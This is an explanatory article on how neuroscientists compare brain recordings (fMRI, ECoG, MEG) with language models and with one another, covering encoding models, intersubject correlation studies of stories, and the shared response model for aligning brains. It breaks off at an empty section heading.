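# Shared brain responses to language and the comparison of language models with brains

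## Brain recordings, language models and the comparison between them

When people listen to the same story, activity in parts of their brains rises and falls together. Neuroscientists measure this shared activity by comparing one listener's brain recording with another's. Over the past decade or so, they have also compared these recordings with language models, the neural networks trained on text that underlie chatbots. They run the story's transcript through a model, take the numbers it computes for each word, and test how well those numbers predict activity in a listener's brain. Some of these predictions have been accurate enough for researchers to argue that models and brains process language in partly the same way.

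One person's brain recordings only partly predict another's, which makes it hard to say how well a model must predict a brain before the two can be said to match. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) predicted one person's recordings from other people's in three existing datasets. They estimated that, even with an unlimited number of other people, the correlation between prediction and recording would be 0.32 in the best dataset and 0.17 in the worst, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the difficulty is that much of what the recordings contain has nothing to do with the story.

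### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds blood flow increases by more than is needed to supply it. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise in blood flow at 30 to 50 per cent and the rise in oxygen use at 10 to 15 per cent. The surplus oxygenated blood slightly alters the magnetic signal that the scanner detects. This response peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade. A scan divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue often 2 mm on a side, and typically measures each one every two seconds. Someone listening to an ordinary podcast hears five or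 six words between measurements.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity directly, with millisecond timing, from electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain. The participants are usually patients with epilepsy whose doctors decide where the electrodes go, so coverage differs between patients and always has gaps. Each electrode also records the summed activity of many neurons. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* gives a figure of roughly 500,000 neurons under each electrode, about as many as in an fMRI voxel.

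Magnetoencephalography (MEG) needs no surgery. Sensors outside the head detect the magnetic fields of synchronous currents in neurons within milliseconds, and the skull barely distorts these fields. Locating the activity is harder, because many arrangements of sources would produce the same readings, and MEG does so to within millimetres or centimetres. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Linguistics and human brain* that MEG largely misses activity on the crowns of the brain's folds, including those of the inferior frontal gyrus, a classical language area.

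Noise is a problem for all of these methods. In fMRI, for example, the response to a stimulus is typically less than 1 per cent of the baseline signal. Small head movements can swamp it, and changes in breathing can imitate it, because carbon dioxide in the blood widens the vessels. Listeners also think about things other than the story. The usual remedy is to present the same stimulus many times and average the recordings, so that whatever is unrelated to the stimulus cancels out. Schrimpf and colleagues point out that language researchers have generally presented each sentence only once, whereas vision researchers show a monkey each picture dozens of times. The dataset in which they reached 0.32 was the one whose participants had read every sentence three times; the corresponding figure for single cells in a monkey's visual cortex is 0.82. Noise limits the score of even a perfect model,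 because no model can use the stimulus to predict the parts of a recording that are unrelated to it. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

### The language network

Following a story also takes hearing, attention and memory, so researchers interested in language itself usually restrict the comparison to the language network. This is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left, that respond selectively to language, whether heard or read. According to Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, these areas help process word meanings and combine words into larger structures. The definition excludes speech perception, articulation and the comprehension of whole discourses. The last exclusion matters when the stimulus is a half-hour story.

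Researchers find the network in each person with a short task called a localizer. The participant lies in the scanner and reads sentences, such as "the speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting", and sequences of pronounceable nonwords, such as "las tuping cusarists fick prell", one word or nonword at a time. In both conditions the participant looks at strings of letters and presses a button on cue, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Voxels that respond more to the sentences are therefore candidates for the language network, and researchers commonly keep the top 10 per cent within each of a few broad zones. The standard version shows each item for 450 milliseconds and takes two six-minute runs. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut the time per item to 200 milliseconds and found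 that a single run of three and a half minutes picked out the areas more effectively than the standard version.

A given point in a standardised brain belongs to the language network in some people and to a different network in others, so averaging people point by point mixes language responses with other responses. Lipkin and colleagues overlaid the localizer maps of 806 people to make an atlas, but emphasised that it does not replace the localizer task. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports high overlap between the areas that six versions of the task identified in the same individual. Differences between people in functional topography, the layout of response patterns in a person's brain, are therefore real and not a by-product of noise. Alignment methods such as the shared response model account for these differences by estimating time courses that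 people have in common while allowing each brain a different map.

### From words to embeddings

Many of these studies use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, given up to 1,024 preceding tokens (words or pieces of words). To make this prediction, it passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers, which has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2. This list is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the preceding words as well as the token itself.

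Older methods such as GloVe derive a single list of numbers for each word from statistics about which words appear near each other in text. GloVe therefore has the same numbers for "shot" whether a photographer takes a shot, a drinker downs one or a basketball player makes one, while GPT-2 has different numbers for each use.

### Fitting and testing an encoding model

Researchers relate embeddings to brain activity by fitting an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus. They need a model because no single number in an embedding corresponds to the activity of a voxel or an electrode. For example, in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used 1,339 electrodes to record brain activity in nine patients with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast.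 The team marked when each of the roughly 5,000 words began and ran the same words through GPT-2. This gave each word an embedding and, at each electrode, a level of activity averaged over 200 milliseconds.

For one electrode, the regression looks for the weights *w* that make this equation fit best across words:

activity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀ + error

Here *x*₁ to *x*₅₀ are the 50 features left after compressing the word's embedding. Goldstein and colleagues estimated the weights from 90 per cent of the words and used them to predict the activity for the other 10 per cent. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time, so that every word had a prediction from a regression fitted without it. Then they correlated the predictions with the recorded activity. They ran this procedure separately for every electrode at each of 161 time lags, from two seconds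 before a word began to two seconds after.

The regression has to be tested on words that were not used to fit it. A regression with many weights can fit chance patterns in its data, including noise, and so match that data closely even if it predicts the responses to new words poorly.

With fMRI, the same method has to be adjusted because the blood response is slow. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, describe the common solution: enter several copies of each feature into the regression, each with a different delay, so that the fitted weights determine the shape of the response in each voxel. Because this multiplies the number of weights, they use ridge regression, which penalises large ones. Fitting each person separately takes a lot of data per person. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*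 includes only eight people, but each of them listened to 27 stories over about six hours.

Successful predictions show only that some of the information in the embeddings is also present in the signal from that voxel or electrode. The regression can give some features more weight and ignore others, so the model and the brain may organise the information quite differently.

### What a correlation of 0.3 amounts to

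The brain score is the correlation between an encoding model's predictions and the held-out activity. Suppose an encoding model predicts activity of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four words, and the electrode records 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both series have a mean of 2.5. For each word, the prediction's distance from the mean times the recording's distance from the mean is 0.75, so the four products add up to 3. The squared distances add up to 5 in each series. The correlation *r* is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, which gives 3 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.6.

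Its square, *r*² = 0.36, means that a straight line fitted between the predictions and the recordings accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the recordings. Small correlations therefore account for little of the variance, with 0.3 corresponding to 9 per cent and 0.1 to 1 per cent. Some studies instead report *R*², which measures the error in the predictions as they stand, without fitting a line first. In the example, every prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 and *R*² is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

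Most real scores are at the low end. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, analysed MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. With GloVe, the peak correlations were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.19, which means GloVe explained between 1 and 4 per cent of the variance.

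Published percentages are often much higher because many researchers normalise the brain score by dividing it by an estimate of the noise ceiling. On the best dataset of Schrimpf and colleagues, a raw correlation of 0.32 counts as 100 per cent, although it accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. The percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from correlation or variance. A model with a raw correlation of 0.16 on that dataset reaches half the ceiling in correlation but a quarter of it in variance.

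### The claim of shared principles

Encoding models were in use before the language models that made them well known. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) traces them back to 2008, when Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI images for 60 nouns from statistics of word use. By 2018, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth had shown that contextual embeddings predict fMRI better than static ones.

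Goldstein and colleagues argued from their podcast recordings that the brain and models like GPT-2 share three computational principles: both predict the next word before it arrives, calculate how surprising it was once it has arrived, and represent words in context. They reported that a word's embedding predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for words to which GPT-2 had assigned a lower probability. GPT-2's embeddings also significantly predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, compared with 160 for GloVe. This advantage disappeared when the team averaged GPT-2's embeddings over all occurrences of a word, which removes the context.

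Later work has called the evidence about prediction into question. Schönmann and colleagues ran the same analysis, including on the original podcast, with the sound of the speech in place of the brain recording. The embedding of an upcoming word also "predicted" the earlier sound, even though a sound cannot anticipate anything. Neighbouring words, such as "Sherlock" and "Holmes", carry information about each other, so a regression can use a word to predict what came before it. This doesn't show that brains do not predict, and Schönmann and colleagues say they think there is other evidence that they do. It also doesn't remove the advantage of contextual embeddings, which appeared again in their own MEG data.

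Goldstein and colleagues' original claim was narrower than their paper's title may suggest. They wrote that shared principles do not imply a shared implementation, since GPT-2's architecture processes in parallel what the brain processes largely word by word. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed more than 30 studies that used eight different measures of success. They called the evidence ambiguous, though they were somewhat encouraged that larger and better models tend to score higher.

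### A person with themselves, with others, and with a model

A brain score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a reference value. One reference value is the agreement between two recordings of the same person listening to the same story. The recordings agree only partly, because they contain noise and because people hear a story differently the second time. Comparisons between people also include differences in functional topography and in how they understand the story. The simplest measure of agreement between people is the intersubject correlation, which is the correlation over time between different people's responses to the same stimulus.

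Comparing a listener's brain recording with a language model, instead of with another listener's recording, changes the correlation in two ways. The model's shortcomings as an account of language lower it, but the lack of measurement noise in the model's embeddings raises it. Suppose that half the variance in each of two listeners' recordings is a common response and the other half is noise. The two recordings will correlate at 0.5. A model that captures only 60 per cent of the variance in the common response will correlate with either recording at about 0.55, which is higher than the correlation between the two listeners.

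## Which brain responses to language people share

Two people who listen to the same story have similar activity in the auditory cortex even if only one of them understands the language. Farther from the auditory cortex, their responses match only if both can follow the story, and in some areas the match is closer if they also interpret it in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from fMRI experiments by Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, which compared listeners using intersubject correlation.

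### How intersubject correlation works

Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, treat the activity of a voxel in one listener as a sum of three parts:

*x*₁(*t*) = *a*₁*c*(*t*) + *b*₁*d*₁(*t*) + *e*₁(*t*)

Here *c*(*t*) is the response to the story that all listeners share, and *d*₁(*t*) is this listener's own response to the story, perhaps because a scene brings back a personal memory. The term *e*₁(*t*) covers everything unrelated to the story, including head movements and thoughts about a shopping list. A second listener has the same *c*(*t*) but different terms *d*₂(*t*) and *e*₂(*t*).

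If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *c* all have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two listeners is *a*₁ × *a*₂. The other parts don't contribute to it because they are unrelated between listeners. When one listener's mind wanders, the other's activity is as likely to be above its mean as below it, so the products cancel over a long story. These parts still add to the variance of each recording, which keeps the correlation below 1. In the earlier example, half the variance is shared, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both √0.5 and the correlation is 0.5.

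With more than two listeners, researchers calculate the correlation in one of two ways:

pairwise = average of *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of listeners

leave-one-out = average over listeners of *r*(*x*ᵢ, mean of everyone else's *x*)

The leave-one-out method gives higher values than the pairwise method because averaging several recordings removes much of their noise. Averaging eight recordings, for example, preserves the common response but reduces the variance of everything else to an eighth. If *s* is the common response's share of the variance in each recording and *n* is the number of listeners, the pairwise correlation is *s* and the leave-one-out correlation is *s* ÷ √(*s* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)). With *s* = 0.5 and nine listeners, the pairwise correlation is 0.5 and the leave-one-out correlation is 0.67. As the group grows, the leave-one-out correlation approaches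 0.71, the correlation between one person's recording and the common response, so researchers also use leave-one-out correlations to estimate noise ceilings.

Researchers using this method don't have to specify in advance how a brain area should respond to a story, because they use one listener's activity to predict another's. They also don't need to model the slow blood response, since it delays the signal in both brains. Activity that falls at the same moments in everyone raises the correlation just as much as activity that rises at the same moments, so a high correlation does not mean that the story made an area more active.

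### Ruling out chance

Activity measured with fMRI changes slowly, so each measurement resembles the ones just before and after it. This autocorrelation makes chance correlations larger. Measuring every 1.5 seconds during a seven-minute story yields 280 measurements, but only 28 blood responses of 15 seconds fit end to end in that time. If all 280 measurements were independent, a correlation of 0.12 between two listeners would be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 28 independent measurements, it would have to reach about 0.37.

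The experiments below deal with this by phase randomisation. A Fourier transform breaks a recording down into waves of different frequencies. The researchers keep the strength of each wave, shift its timing at random, and add the waves up again. The new series fluctuates as slowly as the original, but its peaks fall at different points in the story. The researchers do this a thousand times, recalculating the intersubject correlation each time, to see how high it gets by chance. Sliding each whole recording forwards or backwards by a random interval serves the same purpose.

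Pairwise correlations are not independent of one another. Nine listeners form 36 pairs, and each listener is in eight of them, so one person who falls asleep lowers eight correlations. An ordinary *t*-test would treat the 36 values as separate observations, and Nastase and colleagues advise never using one here. They also mention evidence that randomising the recordings produces too many false positives. An alternative is to draw a new sample of people from the group many times, with some people appearing more than once, and measure how much the typical correlation varies.

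### How much context each area needs

In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) tested how the shared response depends on the order of what people hear. They took a recording of a seven-minute story that Jim O'Grady had told on stage in New York and shuffled its 608 words, its 69 sentences (7.7 seconds long on average) or its 11 paragraphs (38 seconds on average). They also played the story backwards. Fifteen people took part, and the team analysed 11 listeners for each version.

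Early auditory areas responded consistently across listeners to every version, including the backward one. The farther an area was from these, along the temporal lobe and up towards the parietal lobe, the longer the stretches of intact speech it needed to respond consistently.

| Area | Most disrupted version that still produced a shared response |
|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | Story played backwards |
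| Neighbouring parts of the superior temporal gyrus | Words shuffled |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | Sentences shuffled |
| Temporoparietal junction and precuneus | Paragraphs shuffled |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Intact story only |

Lerner and colleagues define a brain area's temporal receptive window as the stretch of past input that can affect the area's response. They expect this window to depend more on the amount of information than on time, since a sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed is still easy to understand.

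The size of the fluctuations in activity, measured by their standard deviation, was indistinguishable across the five versions in every area the team examined. When the sentences came in random order, activity in the temporoparietal junction rose and fell just as much, but at different times in different people. A conventional analysis of how active each area was would have missed this effect of shuffling.

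The team also put the responses to the shuffled stories back into the original order and compared them with the responses to the intact story. If an area needs only a sentence of context, its response to a sentence should be the same wherever the sentence appears. This held in the posterior superior temporal gyrus. In the temporoparietal junction, only the reordered responses to whole paragraphs matched, and in the medial prefrontal cortex none of the reordered responses did. The team left out sentences shorter than six seconds, 46 per cent of the total, because the blood response blurs them together.

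According to *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event based time scales*, Chien and Honey found that listeners' responses to a story aligned quickly in brain areas with short windows and only later in areas with long ones.

Lapses in attention could also explain the results for the areas with the longest windows. A story in random order is hard to follow, so people may stop paying attention, each at a different point, which would make their responses diverge in areas that depend on attention. Seven participants heard all five versions, in an order that varied from person to person, so some already knew the plot when they heard it shuffled. This probably made the shuffled versions easier to follow and reduced the measured effect of shuffling.

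It is also unclear exactly how this ordering relates to the language network. The network usually includes the temporal areas that needed words or sentences, while the precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex lie outside it. The inferior frontal gyrus is harder to place because it contains part of the language network, but Lerner and colleagues listed it among the areas that extract the meaning of the whole story. They compared people at the same anatomical coordinates, without locating the language network in each person.

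### The same story in print and in translation

Responses that depend on sentences and paragraphs might still depend on how those sentences sound. In *Selective and Invariant Neural Responses to Spoken and Written Narratives*, Regev, Honey and colleagues (2013) had nine people listen to the O'Grady story and another nine read it. The readers saw the transcript on a screen, usually one or two words at a time, timed to match O'Grady's speech. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, scoring 10 and 8.9 out of 13.

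Earlier studies had shown that some brain areas respond to both speech and writing, but an area could respond to both and still process them differently. Regev and colleagues therefore correlated each listener's brain activity over time with the readers' average, and each reader's with the listeners' average. Listeners and readers had similar responses in the superior temporal gyrus, the left inferior frontal gyrus, the angular gyrus and the precuneus. Early auditory cortex responded consistently only in the listeners, and early visual cortex only in the readers.

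The shared timing of the words did not produce this match. When participants saw unreadable strings of scrambled letters with the same timing, their responses did not significantly correlate with those of the listeners anywhere in the brain.

Some frontal and parietal areas responded more consistently to one form of the story, spoken or written, than to the other. This is surprising because researchers often think these areas respond similarly to different types of input. The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence for the match between listeners and readers, because the team did not correct the voxel-by-voxel comparison for the number of voxels. However, the team found the same differences in regions it had chosen using a third group of people.

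In this experiment, even a small shared response could be statistically significant. In each of 1,000 randomised datasets, the team noted the highest correlation anywhere in the brain, and it accepted only correlations above 95 per cent of these maxima. For the spoken story, the cut-off was 0.17. With nine listeners and the leave-one-out method, a correlation of 0.17 means that the common response accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in one person's recording, assuming that its share is the same in everyone. A map of significant voxels can therefore include many in which most of the activity is not shared.

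In *Not Lost in Translation*, Honey, Thompson and colleagues (2012) changed the language as well as the voice. A woman told an 11-minute anecdote in Russian, and a man read an English translation in which every sentence began at the same time as its Russian counterpart. Only 6.6 per cent of the English words sounded like their Russian equivalents. The participants were nine native Russian speakers, who also knew English, and nine English speakers who had never learned Russian.

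Comparing the groups in two ways separated the sound of the story from its meaning. When both groups listened to the Russian recording, which only one group understood, their responses matched only in early auditory areas. When each group listened to the story in its own language, responses matched between the groups across much of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the precuneus, and almost as closely as they did within each group.

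Other experiments support both parts of this result. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* (2025) used ECoG to record 20 monolingual speakers of Spanish, English or Mandarin. It describes an encoding of speech sounds shared between a person's own language and one the person could not understand. In *Lipreading a naturalistic narrative in a female population* (2022), responses along the temporal lobes and in the right inferior frontal gyrus and the precuneus correlated between lip-reading a story and hearing it. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used encoding models to extend the cross-language comparison.

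The data from Honey and colleagues do not seriously challenge the strong version of Benjamin Lee Whorf's view that people's language largely determines what they perceive and think, although the team believes they do. All the Russian speakers were bilingual, and Russian and English are both Indo-European languages. The team also found areas, including the right temporoparietal junction, where responses matched significantly less well between the groups than within them. Because the recordings also differed in speaker and background noise, the team could not tell whether language caused this difference.

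### What the shared response might represent

These experiments narrow down what the shared response can be, but they do not identify it. A correlation in the precuneus between readers and listeners rules out a response to sound. The area could still be responding to the plot, the characters' feelings or how exciting the story is. Honey and colleagues suggest that grammar common to both languages, emotional reactions and general knowledge about the world may all contribute.

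Sound can also produce similar responses to recordings that seem different. The loudness of the English and Russian recordings correlated at only 0.04, but after the researchers smoothed both series to imitate the slow blood response, the correlation rose to 0.25 because the sentences began at the same times. They therefore removed whatever they could predict from loudness before comparing the groups. English speakers who listened to the Russian recording heard the full rhythm of the story but shared no responses outside auditory areas, which is further evidence that rhythm alone is not enough to produce shared responses there. However, people who understand a sentence may also react when it ends, whatever it is about, and these reactions would occur at the same times in both languages.

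Nastase and colleagues warn that some stimuli synchronise people's breathing as well as their brain responses, and breathing changes the fMRI signal. Averaging over listeners cannot remove this artefact because it occurs in all of them at the same time.

Attention is harder to separate from language because people must pay attention to understand a story. Regev, Simony and colleagues (2018) presented a spoken story and an unrelated written one at the same time and told participants which to follow. Responses specific to the ignored story stayed mostly within the auditory or visual cortex, while responses to the attended story spread to higher areas. Attention may also produce some of the shared response. If the same scenes grip everyone, their attention will rise and fall together, and so will activity in any area that attention affects.

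### Different understandings of the same words

Some of *d*₁(*t*), the response that only one listener has, reflects differences in how people understand the story, though we have so far treated it as something to filter out. In *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* (2019), people listened to a narrative and then produced lists of words for each short segment. Some pairs of listeners gave very similar lists, many gave quite different ones, and the rest ranged smoothly in between.

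Yeshurun, Swanson, Simony and colleagues (2017), in *Same Story, Different Story*, deliberately gave two groups different background information about the same story. Participants heard a 12-minute recording of a shortened version of J. D. Salinger's "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", in which Arthur telephones his friend Lee late at night because he cannot find his wife. A woman is lying next to Lee, and the story leaves her identity open. Before listening, 20 participants read that she was Arthur's wife and that she and Lee were having an affair. Another 20 read that she was Lee's girlfriend and that Arthur was paranoid.

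Both groups followed the story equally well, answering about 94 per cent of the factual questions correctly, but they explained the characters' behaviour differently. The team then measured the distance between the two groups' average time courses in every voxel and compared it with the distances between randomly mixed groups. The groups' responses differed significantly in 2,009 voxels, including parts of the precuneus, the temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the auditory cortex.

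In 72 per cent of those voxels, the researchers could tell from a person's activity which introduction that person had read, with 66 to 88 per cent accuracy. These figures are probably too high, because the team had chosen the voxels using all 40 participants, including those it then classified. In a separate test, five raters judged how far the two introductions would change a listener's view of each of 179 segments of the story. In 785 of the voxels, the responses differed more in segments where the raters expected a bigger difference in the beliefs listeners would attribute to the characters. These correlations were modest, averaging 0.23.

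Comparing groups still leaves differences between individual brains in the data. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, avoided this by comparing people with themselves. Thirty-six adults listened twice to a dialogue between a bad-tempered customer and a shopkeeper. Halfway through, listeners learn that the shopkeeper is a robot and the customer is trying to survive an apocalypse. On the second hearing, participants knew this from the start. Their brain responses changed more between hearings for the part before the twist than for the part after it.

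Since participants heard both parts twice, repetition alone cannot easily explain the difference. But the opening of any story makes more sense the second time, even without a twist, so Sava-Segal and colleagues also compared five episodes that participants said they had reconsidered with control episodes of the same length, all from before the twist. They found that reinterpretation changed the same person's response to the same words in parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex.

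### Stable traits

Some people may also respond to language in their own way whatever the story is, for example by following the characters more closely than the plot. Researchers can test this by playing the same story to the same people twice. If a person's two recordings match each other better than they match anyone else's, part of the response must be specific to that person. But that part may reflect the person's anatomy, which is the same in both recordings, rather than how they understand language.

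A stronger test would use several stories, because a person's traits should carry over from one story to the next, but their interpretation of a story should not. Nastase and colleagues mostly cite comparisons of broad groups, such as autistic people and controls, or people of different ages. One links children's brain responses to *Sesame Street* with their test scores, and another links adults' responses to a film with age differences in the control of attention. Films combine language with pictures, so these results are only indirect evidence about language. The case for stable differences in how people respond to language is therefore weaker than the case for differences due to interpretation.

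### The same place in different brains

Intersubject correlation compares a voxel in one brain with the voxel at the same standardised coordinates in another. If two listeners' functional topography differs, they can have the same responses in slightly different places and still show a low correlation.

*Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* (2025) gives an example from the visual word form area, a region at the back of the brain that responds to both written words and speech. The researchers measured how much each voxel's response fell when a word was repeated in writing or in speech. Voxels that favoured writing were mixed with voxels that favoured speech, and their arrangement varied strongly between people. Part of this variation may be noise, because the analysis labelled each voxel by whichever effect was larger, however small the difference.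 Real differences on this scale would still make voxel-by-voxel comparisons between people misleading.

Researchers usually blur the data so that small misalignments matter less. The scrambled-story, reading, translation and Salinger experiments all used a filter 6 mm wide, about two voxels, which mixes the activity of neighbouring voxels. This works for responses that are similar over about a centimetre of cortex, but it averages away finer patterns, including any that people share in a different arrangement.

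Suppose one voxel in a listener's temporal lobe responds to the dialogue in a story and its neighbour responds to the descriptions of places, while in another listener these two voxels are swapped. Both brains contain the same two time courses, yet the intersubject correlation could be close to zero in both voxels. Blurring would mix the time courses in each voxel, which would raise the correlation without revealing that there were two separate responses. Recovering them requires a method such as the shared response model, which can match time courses across different voxels.

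## How the shared response model aligns different brains

Suppose the swapped voxels in the two listeners contain the following signals over four time points, where *s*₁ follows the dialogue and *s*₂ follows the descriptions of places:

| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *s*₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1) | *s*₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Person 2 | *s*₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1) | *s*₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1) |

Both signals have a mean of zero, so the correlation between the two people in voxel A is proportional to the sum of the products of their signals at each time point, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The correlation in voxel B is also zero.

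Blurring the data completely would replace both voxels' responses with their average, (1, 0, 0, −1), so the second and third time points could no longer be told apart.

Giving each person their own map from signals to voxels avoids this loss. Each row of a map gives the weights of *s*₁ and *s*₂ in one voxel. Person 1's map has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and person 2's has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Applying each person's map in reverse to their recording recovers *s*₁ and *s*₂, so each recovered series correlates at 1 between the two people.

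Real voxels usually contain mixtures of signals. Suppose that in person 3, voxel A is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and voxel B is (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. Adding the voxels and dividing by √2 gives *s*₁, and subtracting B from A and dividing by √2 gives *s*₂. Reordering the voxels would not separate the signals. An alignment method has to find the weights for these combinations without knowing the signals in advance.

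### Hyperalignment

*A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for doing this called hyperalignment. It treats the activity of all the voxels at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per voxel. In the example, person 1's four points are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Person 2's points are the same corners in a different order. Reflecting the square about a diagonal moves each of person 2's points onto person 1's point for the same moment.

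With real data the points never match exactly, so hyperalignment uses the Procrustes transformation, the combination of rotation and reflection that brings the paired points as close together as possible. Rotations and reflections do not change the distances between one person's points, so two moments with similar activity patterns before the alignment still have similar patterns afterwards.

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and analysed 1,000 voxels in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to faces and objects. They rotated the second person's data onto the first person's, the third person's onto the average of those two, and so on. Then they realigned everyone's data to the group average. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, which uses the same procedure, notes that the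 choice of the first person is arbitrary.

The team fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested them on the other by matching 18-second segments between people. They identified 70.6 per cent of the segments correctly, compared with 32.0 per cent when they aligned the brains by anatomy alone and less than 1 per cent expected by chance.

These rotations had as many dimensions as there were voxels, far more than the test required. Haxby and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the group's average response. With only the top 35 directions, they still identified 68.3 per cent of the segments. But they discarded the other dimensions after the alignment, so noise in those dimensions had already influenced the rotations.

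### The equation

In 2015, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, made the reduction part of the alignment. Their shared response model (SRM) describes the recording of person *i* as

*X*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ*S* + *E*ᵢ

- *X*ᵢ is the recording, with a row for each of *v* voxels and a column for each of *d* time points.
- *S* contains *k* time courses, which are the same for everyone. The researcher chooses *k*, usually far smaller than *v*.
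- *W*ᵢ is the person's map, with *v* rows and *k* columns. It gives the weight of each shared time course in each voxel and so describes the person's functional topography.
- *E*ᵢ is the remainder, which includes both noise and the person's own response to the story.

The columns of each map must be orthonormal, meaning that each has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the others. In symbols, *W*ᵢᵀ*W*ᵢ = *I*, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This makes a map easy to reverse, because multiplying a recording by *W*ᵢᵀ projects it into the shared space, the small set of time courses common to all participants.

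Fitting the model means finding the maps and time courses that minimise the squared error, added up over all people, voxels and time points:

minimise Σᵢ ‖*X*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ*S*‖²

Chen and colleagues adopted a criterion that counts any activity the shared time courses leave unexplained as error. This avoids a problem with minimising the disagreement inside the shared space, Σᵢ ‖*W*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ − *S*‖². The two criteria have the same solution when *k* equals *v*, but with a smaller *k* the second often gives poor results. Its error can be low just because nobody has much activity in the chosen directions, which makes all the projections close to zero. When Chen and colleagues tried it on the *Raiders* data, accuracy on new data got worse as training error fell.

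### Finding the maps and the time courses

The maps would be easy to calculate if the shared time courses were known, and the reverse is also true. The algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Give each person a random orthonormal map.
2. Project everyone's recording into the shared space and average the results: *S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *W*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ, where *m* is the number of people.
3. For each person, calculate *X*ᵢ*S*ᵀ, factor it by singular value decomposition into *UDV*ᵀ, and set *W*ᵢ = *UV*ᵀ.
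4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

In step 3, *X*ᵢ*S*ᵀ is a table of how closely each voxel follows each shared time course. The singular value decomposition splits this table into a rotation, a stretch (*D*) and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the orthonormal map that fits the table best.

In the two-voxel example, suppose *S* currently consists of *s*₁ and *s*₂. Person 2's voxel A contains *s*₂, so its products with *s*₁ add up to 0 and its products with *s*₂ add up to 4. The table for person 2 therefore has the rows (0, 4) and (4, 0). It stretches both directions by a factor of 4, and removing the stretch leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the correct map.

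If both people's maps started as the identity matrix, the algorithm would never separate the two signals. Step 2 would average *s*₁ and *s*₂ in each voxel, producing (1, 0, 0, −1) twice, so both people would have the same table in step 3 and get the same new map. Random starting maps make this kind of failure very unlikely.

The solution is not unique, even when the fit is perfect. Rotating the shared time courses and adjusting every map to match leaves the error unchanged, so (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2 would fit all three people as well as *s*₁ and *s*₂ do. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a single shared time course that the brain has a separate signal for, say, dialogue. To compare two separately fitted models, they first have to rotate one onto the other.

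*FastSRM* (Richard and Thirion, 2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring the shared time courses to be uncorrelated with one another. On recordings of 17 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*, this made the estimated time courses more stable. The requirement works only if the time courses differ in variance, so it would not help in the two-voxel example, where both have a variance of 1.

### Allowing for uncertainty

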